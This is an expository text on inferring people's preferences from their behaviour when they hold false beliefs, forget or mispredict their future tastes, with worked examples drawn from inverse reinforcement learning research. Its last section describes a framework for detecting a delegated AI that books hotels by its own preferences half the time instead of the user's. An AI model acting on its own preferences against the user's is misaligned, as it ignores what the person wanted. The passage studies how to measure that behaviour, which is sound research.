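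A choice can reveal such a forecast. Suppose Lena can have $15 automatically in six months, or $20 if she remembers to send an email then. If she cares only about the average payout and the email is no trouble, she should choose the $20 only if she thinks she has at least a 75% chance of remembering. If her real chance is 50%, the $20 offer is worth $10 on average, so choosing it costs her $5 on average.

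An analyst who assumes that Lena forecasts her memory correctly will conclude that she prefers a 50% chance of $20 to a certain $15, and so enjoys taking risks. If she then forgets to send the email, an analyst who assumes that she remembered will conclude that she doesn't think $20 is worth the effort of sending it. Both conclusions are wrong. An assistant that reminded her when the payment was due would serve her better than one that had learned either preference.

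Asking Lena whether she wants a reminder may not help, because someone who expects to remember has little reason to accept one. People may also choose the offers they are most likely to misjudge. Letzler and Tasoff (2012), in *Everyone Believes In Redemption*, asked people in a laboratory experiment how likely they were to redeem a mail-in form, and found that those with the highest expectations were the most overoptimistic. The choices of customers who buy a product for its mail-in rebate may therefore be especially poor evidence of what rebates are worth to people. Forgetting may not be the only reason people fail to redeem, since some may remember the form but keep putting it off.

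*Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) found that people overestimate how often they will look back on events in their lives, because they consider how much they would like to reminisce rather than how easily the event will come to mind. Someone who pays extra for a holiday partly for the memories may be paying for hours of reminiscing that never happen. An analyst who assumed that this person's forecast was accurate would overestimate how much the person values each hour of reminiscing, or the holiday itself.

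Overconfidence would also mislead an observer using the particle filter. A forgetful walker who trusted their memory would look at the object once and leave, just like a walker with a perfect memory. The filter would probably at first underestimate how much this walker forgets, so the assistant might withhold a reminder the walker needed.

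## Allowing for false beliefs and wrong forecasts

Some people who want a room at 20 °C set the thermostat to 30 °C because they think the room will warm up faster. A model that treats them as understanding thermostats will infer that they like a very hot room. Including their false belief in the model would correct this, but the belief is rarely known and often has to be inferred from the same behaviour as the preference.

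### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Evans and colleagues approach this by listing possible people instead of possible preferences. Each candidate has utilities, a probability for each way the world might be, a level of random noise and a way of discounting delayed rewards. A candidate who sees something relevant, such as a sign on a closed shop, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, then chooses the next step by the Boltzmann formula. The observer gives every candidate $\theta$ a prior probability and adjusts it after watching what the person does:

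$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

Take the man who walks past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether he prefers noodles and on whether he thought the shop was open. Suppose also that a man who wants noodles and thinks the shop is open takes this route 90% of the time, and anyone else takes it 10% of the time.

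| The man | Probability before the walk | Chance of this walk | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers noodles, thinks the shop is open | 25% | 90% | 75% |
| Prefers noodles, knows it is closed | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| Prefers vegetarian food, thinks the shop is open | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| Prefers vegetarian food, knows it is closed | 25% | 10% | 8% |

The observer is now 83% sure that the man prefers noodles and 83% sure that he thought the shop was open. These conclusions depend on each other. If a friend mentions that the man had read about the closure that morning, the probability that he prefers noodles falls back to 50%, because someone who knows the shop is closed has no reason to walk there, however much he likes noodles. If the friend says the man hadn't heard about the closure, the probability rises to 90%.

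To see whether people reason in this way, Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain a walk like this one in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew or liked. Another 31 explained why someone passed up a nearby doughnut shop for a second branch further on. For each walk, the three kinds of explanation that participants found most plausible were also the model's top three. Many of the participants' explanations involved false beliefs, for example that the walker didn't know about the nearer branch. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation for both the participants and the model.

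### Failing to foresee temptation

People can also be wrong about what they will do. Alice, who sets out for the vegetarian café and ends up eating doughnuts, is what Evans and colleagues call a naive planner. She assumes her future self will value the options as she does now. In their model, a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards.

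Suppose $k = 1$, the café is worth 8 on arrival, and doughnuts are worth 8 on arrival and −6 a step later. One doughnut shop is three steps from Alice's starting point, and an identical branch is on the direct route to the café, which is six steps away. From the start, the nearer doughnut shop is worth 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.8.

| Where Alice is | Value of doughnuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 1.14 |
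| At the door of the second branch, two steps from the café | 5 | 2.67 |

She sets off for the café and changes her mind at the door. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes foresees the change of mind and takes a route that avoids the second branch. Even if that route is two steps longer, the café is still worth 8/9 (about 0.89), more than the nearer doughnut shop.

Alice's lapse is evidence about her tastes. If the café were worth less than 5.6 to her, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop. If it were worth more than 15, she would have walked past the second shop. An observer who knew the other numbers could place the café's value between 5.6 and 15, compared with a total of 2 for the doughnuts. Temptation explains her choice only if the café's value falls within this range, so the model gives temptation a lower rating when it has no other evidence about the walker.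 When 120 people first saw the walker go to the café twice, and learned that the walker knew the area well, they gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation.

In a harder case, the walker eats doughnuts on two of three occasions and on the third reaches the café by the long route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, because the detour suggests an attempt to avoid temptation. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The 0.59 depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

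Of 50 human judges, 54% also said that the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so 54% is not reliably more than half, and the experiment gives little support to the café as the answer. It is better evidence that the judges did not simply count meals, since nearly all of them would then have said doughnuts. Agreement with human judges also does not prove that an inference is correct, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard for testing such methods.

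### Learning how someone thinks the world works

The walker had one simple false belief, but people can also be wrong about how actions lead to outcomes in general, as with the thermostat. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate such beliefs by watching people do tasks whose goals are known, then use those estimates to interpret behaviour when the goal is unknown.

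Suppose someone says they want the room at 18 °C and sets the thermostat to 28. On other evenings they say they want 20 and set it to 30, or say they want 22 and set it to 32. If they set it to 31 one evening without saying what temperature they want, an observer can infer that they want 21.

For more complicated tasks, the method uses the same kind of formula as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The value that a person sees in taking action $a$ in state $s$ during task $i$ is

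$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr],$$

and they choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i(s,a)}$. Here $R_i$ is the reward for the task, $V_i(s')$ is the value of continuing from the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. $T$ gives the probability that each action leads to each next state. The usual approach sets $T$ to the true probabilities and searches for $R$. Reddy and colleagues take $R$ as known and search for the $T$ that makes the person's actions most likely.

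Observing one task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs, because a belief that whatever they do will turn out perfectly can explain any behaviour on that task. If the observer had only seen the person ask for 20 °C and set the thermostat to 30, the data would fit a belief that every setting produces 20 °C. Observing several tasks rules this out, because the same $T$ has to explain behaviour directed at different goals. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that people expect only results that some available action could really produce. In simulations where a person had mixed up the controls of a game, this assumption helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but gave uneven results when it varied from place to place.

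They also simulated someone moving an object with arrow keys. The person thought the keys set the object's speed, but each press accelerated it, so the object kept overshooting the target or swinging back and forth around it. The method correctly learned from these failures that the person ignored inertia.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether learning a person's beliefs first helps to find an unknown reward. In a simulated grid with mixed-up controls, inverse reinforcement learning failed when it assumed that the person understood the controls, but found accurate rewards when it used the learned beliefs. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their errors. Their method avoids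 the problem because it learns the beliefs from a first set of tasks whose rewards are already known.

Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine known tasks was to land at a different site. The players often crashed, and their actions suited a slower version of the game better than the real one. An assistant used the slower version to infer where the player meant each button press to take the craft, then fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real game. Players landed successfully much more often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

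This is good evidence that the slower model is useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. A player who knows how fast the craft falls but can't react quickly enough might press the same buttons. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might similarly know the real rules but plan with a simpler version because the real ones are too hard to think through. The assistant can help in either case, but telling players the true speed would help only those who had it wrong.

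The study also did not test whether the method can discover what real people want, because everyone had the same known goal of landing between the flags. To infer an unknown goal, an observer has to assume that people act sensibly given their beliefs, and that those beliefs are the same as when the goal was known. The second assumption fails if people have forgotten something in the meantime, or if an AI system they are judging has changed what they expect.

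### Projection bias

Some of the most systematic wrong forecasts concern people's own future tastes. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. If $u(c,s)$ is the utility of consuming $c$ in state $s$, someone who is now in state $s'$ predicts

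$$\tilde u(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s').$$

The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, for someone who forecasts their future tastes accurately, to 1, for someone who expects their tastes not to change.

Suppose a packet of crisps is worth 8 to Maya when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, while fruit is worth 4 to her in either state. She is hungry now and has to order a snack for a time when she will be full. If she gives equal weight to the crisps' value when she is full and their value now, she predicts that they will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, so she orders them. When they arrive, they are worth only 2 to her, and she would have been better off with the fruit.

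An analyst who assumes that her forecast was accurate will conclude that she values crisps at more than 4 when full, and an assistant that relied on this would keep giving her crisps after meals. An analyst who knows that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that crisps are worth 8 to her when hungry can conclude from the order only that they are worth more than 0 to her when full.

If Maya also reveals how much she expects to value the crisps, for example through the price she is willing to pay, the analyst can solve for her future taste:

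$$u(c,s) = \frac{\tilde u(c,s \mid s') - \alpha\,u(c,s')}{1-\alpha} = \frac{5 - 0.5 \times 8}{0.5} = 2.$$

The answer is sensitive to $\alpha$. An analyst who used 0.4 would get 3, and one who used 0.6 would get 0.5. An analyst can estimate $\alpha$ from orders that Maya places when her state won't change. She values crisps at 8 if she is hungry both when she orders and when they arrive, and at 2 if she is full both times. Her forecast of 5 is halfway between these values, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the model is right, she should also predict 5 when she is full and orders for a time when she will be hungry.

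Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, used these four combinations in the snack experiment that inspired Norman's lunch orders. They varied when the office workers chose and whether the snack would arrive just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Loewenstein and colleagues give the share of workers who chose an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar.

| State when choosing | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
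|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

The workers did allow for their future hunger, since those who expected to be hungry chose more unhealthy snacks. But their hunger at the time of choosing also affected their choices. Converting the shares to log odds, as in the Boltzmann formula, gives a rough estimate of $\alpha$. On that scale, the choices of hungry workers who expected to be full were about 31% of the way from those of workers who were full both times to those of workers who were hungry both times. The choices of full workers who expected to be hungry fell short of those of workers who were hungry both times by about 44% of the same distance.

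These estimates assume that all the workers have the same tastes. They also assume, as Loewenstein and colleagues do in their reading of the table, that people choose correctly when they will be in the same state later as they are now. Bernheim's objection about Norman applies here too, since hunger may have changed what the workers cared about without giving them false beliefs about next week.

The objection is weaker when people make predictions that prove wrong. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of high-school students who smoked occasionally thought they might still be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Projection bias would explain this, because someone who isn't addicted underestimates how strongly an addict wants to smoke. But heavy smokers also underestimated their chances of continuing, so some of the error may come from overconfidence about self-control.

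In another study they cite, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42% of cancer patients. One explanation is that people value each day more as death approaches, and healthy people don't foresee how much more. If so, an AI system that based medical decisions on instructions a patient wrote while healthy could refuse treatment the patient now wants. The two groups contained different people, though, so the gap doesn't measure how much anyone changed their mind.

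### Purchases that depend on the day's mood

Someone making a single decision about whether to buy a tent can err in either direction. On an enthusiastic day they will overestimate how much they will enjoy camping, and on a dull day they will underestimate it. But Loewenstein and colleagues show that repeated chances to buy lead to too many purchases, because a person who wrongly leaves without a tent can come back tomorrow, while one who wrongly buys it usually has to keep it.

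Suppose a tent costs $60 and will last for 10 trips, each worth $5 on average. It is worth $50, so the customer shouldn't buy it. On one visit in ten she feels so keen that a trip seems worth $9. With $\alpha = 0.5$, she then values the tent at

$$10 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 10 \times (9-5) = 70$$

dollars and buys it. Over 20 visits, there is an 88% chance that she has at least one such day. An analyst who sees only the sale will infer that the tent is worth at least $60 to her. Someone who also sees all the visits on which she left without it will have a better idea of what it is usually worth to her.

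Returns provide a second decision about the same item, after the mood at the time of ordering has passed. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied orders for cold-weather items. They estimate that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the customer is 3.95% more likely to return the item, so a return rate of 10% would become about 10.4%. Projection bias predicts this, because people who order a coat on a very cold day overestimate how much they will want it later.

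The effect is small, and projection bias is not the only possible cause. Very cold days might attract customers who are less sure that they want a coat and would return more of them even without projection bias. Or customers may judge correctly how much they like a warm coat in cold weather but wrongly expect the cold to last. Loewenstein and colleagues note that the distinction between this error and projection bias makes little difference to their model. It would make more difference to a shopping assistant, since a weather forecast would correct the mistaken expectation about the weather but might not correct projection bias.

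*Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* finds a similar pattern for household appliances. Shops sell more air conditioners on hot days and fewer tumble dryers on hot, windy ones, while the weather does not affect sales of appliances that are equally useful at any temperature. But people also search less thoroughly for air conditioners when it is hot, and the paper notes that models of memory and attention can explain these patterns. A hot day may remind people that they need an air conditioner, in which case buying one could correct an earlier oversight.

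Other errors can also look like projection bias. Loewenstein and colleagues discuss health-club members who chose a flat monthly fee and ended up paying $17 per visit when they could have paid $10. Perhaps they expected to stay as enthusiastic as they were on the day they joined, or perhaps they were naive planners like Alice who expected to have more self-control.

A single choice rarely distinguishes projection bias from naive impatience, but comparing people's plans with their later behaviour sometimes can. Both errors predict that people who are getting richer will save less than they planned. Projection bias predicts this because people don't foresee how used they will become to a higher standard of living. People who are getting poorer also underestimate how far they will adjust to having less, so projection bias predicts that they will save more than they planned, while naive impatience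 predicts that they will still save less.

### People who are still learning

Experience corrects some wrong forecasts. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people made offers for an object without realising how attached its owners had become to it. Over five rounds of feedback, their offers rose towards the most profitable level. When the researchers switched to a different object of similar value, the offers were too low again, because the bidders had learned the price of the first object but not how to forecast attachment.

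If an observer assumes only that a film viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn only the viewer's favourite type of film. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves this with a viewer who watches only thrillers from the first day. This viewer might like only thrillers or might like every type equally, and makes no mistakes in either case, so watching for longer will not reveal which is true.

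Finding the best type is easy under this assumption, because the observer can guess that the viewer's latest choice is their favourite. Apart from the first guess, the observer's total loss is then no larger than the viewer's.

If the viewer's choices approach the Boltzmann formula as their beliefs improve, the observer can also estimate the gaps in value:

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N(a)}{N(b)},$$

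where $N(a)$ is the number of times the viewer has chosen $a$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a viewer really values thrillers at 1 more than comedies, but for the first 20 films believes the opposite. After that the viewer knows better. Ignoring random variation, the observer's estimates would be as follows.

| Films watched | Share that are thrillers | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | −1.00 |
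| 100 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 72% | 0.95 |

The early mistakes stay in the count, but they matter less and less. An observer who knew when the viewer had finished learning could avoid the problem by dropping the first 20 films. The paper's bound on the error has one part for random variation in choices and another for the viewer's mistakes. Both parts are larger when the viewer rarely chooses one of the options, so the types chosen least often are the hardest to value.

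The guarantee depends on the viewer's beliefs becoming accurate. If someone watches one bad horror film, wrongly decides the whole genre is bad and never revises that opinion, more data will make the observer confident that the viewer wouldn't enjoy any horror film. The paper proves its results mathematically and doesn't test them on people. The bidding experiment suggests the assumption is safer for things people choose repeatedly, such as films, than for a house or a career.

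### When regret shows a wrong forecast

People often express regret when they learn that they were wrong, but they can also regret a choice that was sensible when they made it, so regret alone doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. Suppose 100 people buy tickets to different outdoor concerts, and each thinks there is an 80% chance of enjoying it. If they are right about the odds, about 20 will still have a bad time. These 20 were unlucky, and an analyst should keep their purchases as evidence that they wanted to go. If 50 regret going, the forecasts were wrong, because chance alone would hardly ever push the number above about 30.

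A single regret doesn't show whether someone had bad luck or made a bad forecast, but the reason for it may. If the weather forecast gave a 20% chance of rain and it rained, the person was unlucky. If they left the concert early because they hate standing for three hours, as they had at every previous concert, they knew enough to make a better forecast. It helps to record what people expect before they choose, since they may misremember it once they know the result.

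Changes of taste are harder to classify. If Maya regrets ordering crisps once she is full, her taste has changed since she ordered, but she could have predicted that. As with Norman, an analyst can compare her forecast with how she feels on the day. If she expects the crisps to be worth 5 and finds they are worth 2, her forecast was wrong. If she correctly predicts 2 and orders them anyway, the analyst should look for an explanation other than projection bias, such as habit.

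A change in preferences that nobody could have foreseen does not make an earlier choice a mistake. Suppose someone buys a year's subscription to the opera, then makes a new group of friends in the spring and comes to prefer jazz. An assistant should start suggesting jazz without concluding that they never cared for opera.

An assistant that treated every regret as a mistake would also be too cautious. It would learn to steer people away from anything that sometimes goes badly, including concerts they enjoy four times out of five.

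## Fitting several kinds of error together and testing the result

Someone who regrets going to a concert may have overlooked that the ticket said there were no seats, forgotten how much they hated standing at the last one, or expected to mind it less this time. People can make all these errors at once, and an analyst who allows for only one will attribute the effects of the others to it. A joint model has a separate parameter for each error, and the analyst looks for the rewards and error parameters that together make the observed choices most likely.

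Different kinds of error are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same choices. Suppose Tom would choose A over B 73% of the time if he made only random errors, but actually chooses it 44% of the time. He may overlook A 40% of the time. He may always notice A but expect it to be worth 1.25 less than it is. Or he may forget what he likes about A 63% of the time, and then think B is better by 1. Each explanation predicts the same 44%, as does a mild preference for B with only random errors.

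More choices of the same kind won't help tell the errors apart, but a change that affects only one of them might. Moving A to the top of the list should raise its share from 44% to 73% if Tom has been overlooking it, but should make no difference if he has been misjudging it.

### Estimating biased beliefs and information costs together

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, developed a joint model that they call inverse bounded rational control. It assumes that a person acts to maximise

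$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t v(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] - \lambda_1 I_{\text{habit}} - \lambda_2 I_{\text{world}} - \lambda_3 I_{\text{surprise}}.$$

The first term is the usual expected reward, where $v(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The other three are information penalties. $I_{\text{habit}}$ measures how far the person's decisions depart from a default, such as a clinical guideline. $I_{\text{world}}$ measures how far their beliefs about the world depart from a neutral reading of the evidence, and $I_{\text{surprise}}$ measures how much new evidence changes their beliefs. Someone with a low $\lambda_2$ is optimistic, because the penalty for believing that things will go well is small. Someone with a high $\lambda_3$ dislikes surprises and tends to make up their mind early.

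In one simulation, a doctor must decide whether a patient is ill. The patient has a 50% chance of being ill, and each test is right 70% of the time. The doctor loses 1 for each test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. An unbiased doctor waits for three positive tests in a row, which make the chance of illness 93%. If a doctor declares the patient ill after only two, a calculation with these payoffs gives at least three possible explanations.

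| Explanation | Test accuracy the doctor assumes | Chance of illness the doctor infers | Loss from a wrong diagnosis | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates the tests | 80% | 94% | 36 | Telling the doctor how accurate the tests are |
| Dislikes revising beliefs | 70% | 84% | 36 | Encouraging another test |
| Minds wrong diagnoses less | 70% | 84% | 27 | Nothing, if the doctor's priorities are the ones to serve |

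Jarrett and colleagues simulated doctors of the first two kinds. For both doctors, a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times as bad as a correct one was good. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumed that both were rational, which put them in the third row, and it estimated the ratio as 2.7 for one and 2.6 for the other. The margins of error were about 0.3, so the estimates were also too close to distinguish the two doctors. The joint model distinguished them after 1,000 simulated cases.

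But Jarrett and colleagues gave the joint model the true rewards, which ruled out the third explanation from the start. They then applied the model to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, again with rewards they had chosen. Doctors seemed much less optimistic about patients who were over 75 or had a genetic risk factor. If doctors think a brain scan is more worthwhile for these patients, that preference could appear in the model as a difference in optimism.

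### Assuming the errors or learning them

An analyst who assumes the wrong kind of error can reach absurd conclusions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student's forecast was wrong, but a model that allows only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant using that model might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

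Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data instead. They trained a neural network to predict what a person would do, given a map and a reward, and then searched for the reward that best explained the person's behaviour. A network that can represent any planner can explain any behaviour with any reward, so they assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the rewards for some tasks are known, or that people are close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

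They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in grid mazes, including impatient, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned when it planned with the rewards it had inferred.

| Method | Optimal person | Optimal person with random noise | Average over all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes an optimal person | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% |
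| Network assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% |
| Network learns the errors, with some rewards known | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| Network learns the errors, starting from an optimal planner | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner with no allowance for bias | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% |

Learning the errors did better on average than assuming the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues still conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs this benefit, because an exact planner earned 98.1% when the person was optimal. That comparison seems to undervalue learning, since the exact planner earned less than 9% once the same person's choices were noisy. A better reason to build in known errors is that the learning methods used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than most people will ever provide.

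### What a wrong error model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than learning nothing. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a much larger one further away. A machine that uses the Boltzmann formula will go from being uncertain about the distant reward to being confident, wrongly, that it can't be much better.

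When a machine models the error correctly, irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour. In one simulation, a driver who plans far ahead merges into a gap between two cars, however much they care about speed. A driver who looks only a few steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to try to overtake if they care a lot. There were four possible rewards, so identifying the right one took two bits of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provided about one bit and the far-sighted driver's almost none.

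The machine doesn't always need an exact model. In many of their simulations, Chan and colleagues got much better results than with the Boltzmann formula by assuming the right type of error, even when they got its strength wrong. This helps when we know that a person is short-sighted but not by how much. It helps less with someone like Tom, whose type of error is uncertain.

If the kind of error is unknown, an analyst can at least measure how noisy someone's choices are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues told people which reward to pursue in some practice tasks and fitted the Boltzmann coefficient $\beta$ to their behavior. They fitted it separately for each type of feedback, because people may find it easy to compare two routes but hard to demonstrate a good one.

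They found that it is safer to set $\beta$ too low than too high. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and someone picks B by accident. This choice makes the reverse ranking 2.7 times as likely as the true one if $\beta = 1$, and 148 times as likely if $\beta = 5$. In a study of seven people using slippery controls, fitting $\beta$ improved what the machine learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

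Fitting $\beta$ also helped with some simulated biases, including short-sightedness, but not with optimism. A good fit didn't guarantee that the inferred reward was right. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann formula matched behaviour almost perfectly, but it fit about equally well with every reward that Ghosal and colleagues tried.

All models of human choice are somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it can. Suppose people can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a machine sees one person choose 0.7319 and infers that this person wants a high setting. But people who want a low setting may have an odd attraction to settings very close to 0.7319. If the range of those settings is narrow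 enough, the machine's model is almost right about how people behave overall but wrong about the one choice it has seen.

Such a coincidence is unlikely, and Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If $r$ is the reward that a correct model would infer and $\tilde r$ is the one inferred with the wrong model, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde r - r \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

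Here $D$ is the average divergence between the model's choice probabilities and the person's, and $c$ measures how sharply choices distinguish between rewards. Suppose someone values A at 1 more than B but overlooks A 5% of the time. They choose A 69% of the time instead of 73%, so the Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap in value as 0.82. $D$ is then 0.0033. If the gap must lie between −1 and 1, $c$ is about 0.09 and the formula allows an error of up to 0.27, compared with the actual error of 0.18.

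The result doesn't cover the same person if they overlook A 40% of the time, as Tom may do. It requires each choice of B to count more and more heavily against a high value for A as that value rises. But someone who overlooks A that often will choose B at least 40% of the time, however much they like A, so the evidence against a high value levels off. Hong and colleagues suggest that the condition is natural because making chocolate more attractive should never lead anyone to switch to vanilla, but inattentive people fit that description and can still violate the condition.

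In their experiments, smaller errors in the model did lead to smaller errors in the reward. One experiment used recordings of ten people playing the game Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then tried to infer the position of the landing pad using models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The estimates improved as the models got closer to the imitation. This was a fairly easy test, because only one number was unknown and every improved model already included part of the imitation.

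Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits best, which is usually false, and measure errors by the numerical distance between rewards. A reward of 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee is numerically very close to a reward of 0 for tea and 0.01 for coffee, but the two rank the drinks in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead compare how rewards rank courses of action, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

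For example, if a slight bias moves A's share of the vote from 51% to 49%, the inferred ranking reverses. This does little harm when the options are almost equally good. But the vote may also be close because few raters checked a dangerous dose, and then the reversal matters a great deal.

Some errors in the model are harmless. If someone's choices follow the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 2$ and the analyst assumes $\beta = 1$, every inferred reward gap is twice its true size, but the ranking is right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that two rewards rank all courses of action identically in a given environment only if they differ in one or more of three ways: one reward may be a positive multiple of the other, it may add a bonus for entering a state and take it back on leaving, or it may move reward between the possible results of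 an action without changing the average.

### Testing a fitted model

A sensible first test is to simulate people with known preferences and see whether the method recovers them. Chan and colleagues explain that real people are less suitable because scoring the method would require knowing what each person really wants, and researchers could be wrong about that for the same reasons the method could. Some of the simulated people should make errors that the model leaves out, since a model tested only on the errors it includes will look better than it is.

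The next test is to predict real choices under new conditions. Suppose Dina picks phone plan B over plan A 73% of the time. In one model, B is worth 1 more to her than A. In another, A is worth 1 more, but she wrongly believes it has a roaming charge that lowers its value by 2.

| Condition | Chooses B if she prefers B | Chooses B if she prefers A but has a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | 73% | 73% |
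| Plans in reverse order | 73% | 73% |
| B's price rises by an amount worth 1 to her | 50% | 50% |
| Page states clearly that A has no roaming charge | 73% | 27% |

Both models would pass the first three tests, even with data on a million choices. The last test can distinguish between them because it is the only one that changes what she believes about the charge. An analyst therefore also needs to compare the model's predictions with choices people make when they are better informed, and to decide what information to give them according to which error is in doubt.

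In one of the maze experiments by Shah and colleagues, the version that predicted a person's actions better inferred much worse preferences. This version adjusted the planner and rewards together without first training the network to imitate an optimal planner, while the other version did that training first. When the person was optimal, the first version predicted 72% of their actions in new mazes, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. The second predicted 64%. But a machine that used the first version's rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the second. The first version's network had presumably learned to predict the person through its planner, with hardly any help from the rewards. A developer who chose between the two versions by their predictions would have chosen the one with the worse rewards.

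Often, several rewards will pass all these tests. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens under most models of behaviour, even when the model is correct. The analyst should then report the whole range. Before Dina reads about the roaming charge, B could be worth anything from 1 more than A to 1 less. An assistant shouldn't choose between them for her, but it could safely recommend a third plan that beats both at either end of the range. Rewards that differ only in harmless ways don't need to be listed separately, as long as the assistant will act in the same environment.

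### Comparing a delegated AI's preferences with the user's

An analyst can also test whether an AI system that makes choices for someone has the same preferences as that person. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, separates alignment (how similar the AI's preferences are to the user's) from compliance (how often the AI follows the user's preferences instead of its own). An AI with very different preferences could still make all the right choices if it always complied, but even a small drop in compliance could then do a lot of harm.

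In Suleymanov's model, the probability that the AI chooses option $x$ from a menu is

$$P(x) = \alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{U} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{V}.$$

The user's utilities are $u$, the AI's own are $v$, and $\alpha$ is the AI's compliance. $U$ and $V$ are the totals of $u$ and $v$ over all the options on the menu. Each fraction is the Boltzmann formula with $u(x)$ written in place of $e^{\beta r(x)}$. Suppose an AI books hotels for a user whose utilities for hotels A, B and C are 6, 3 and 1. The AI's own utilities are 1, 3 and 6, and it complies half the time.

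| Hotels available | User's choices | AI's choices if it ignored the user | AI's actual bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60%, 30%, 10% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 35%, 30%, 35% |
| A and B | 67%, 33% | 25%, 75% | 46%, 54% |

The AI books A more often than B when C is available, but B more often than A when C isn't. If a single Boltzmann formula described its choices, removing C would not change the ratio of A bookings to B bookings. Suleymanov proves that these ratios stay fixed across all menus only if the AI shares the user's preferences, always complies, or never complies. So if the ratios change, the AI must have different preferences and comply only some of the time.

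If the analyst can also see the user's own choices, such a change is enough to identify everything in the model. In the example, the analyst can try different values of $\alpha$, subtracting the user's part from the bookings each time. Only $\alpha = 0.5$ leaves the same ratio of A to B, 1 to 3, in both rows. If the ratios never change and the bookings match the user's choices, the analyst can't tell whether the AI shares the user's preferences or just complies with them.

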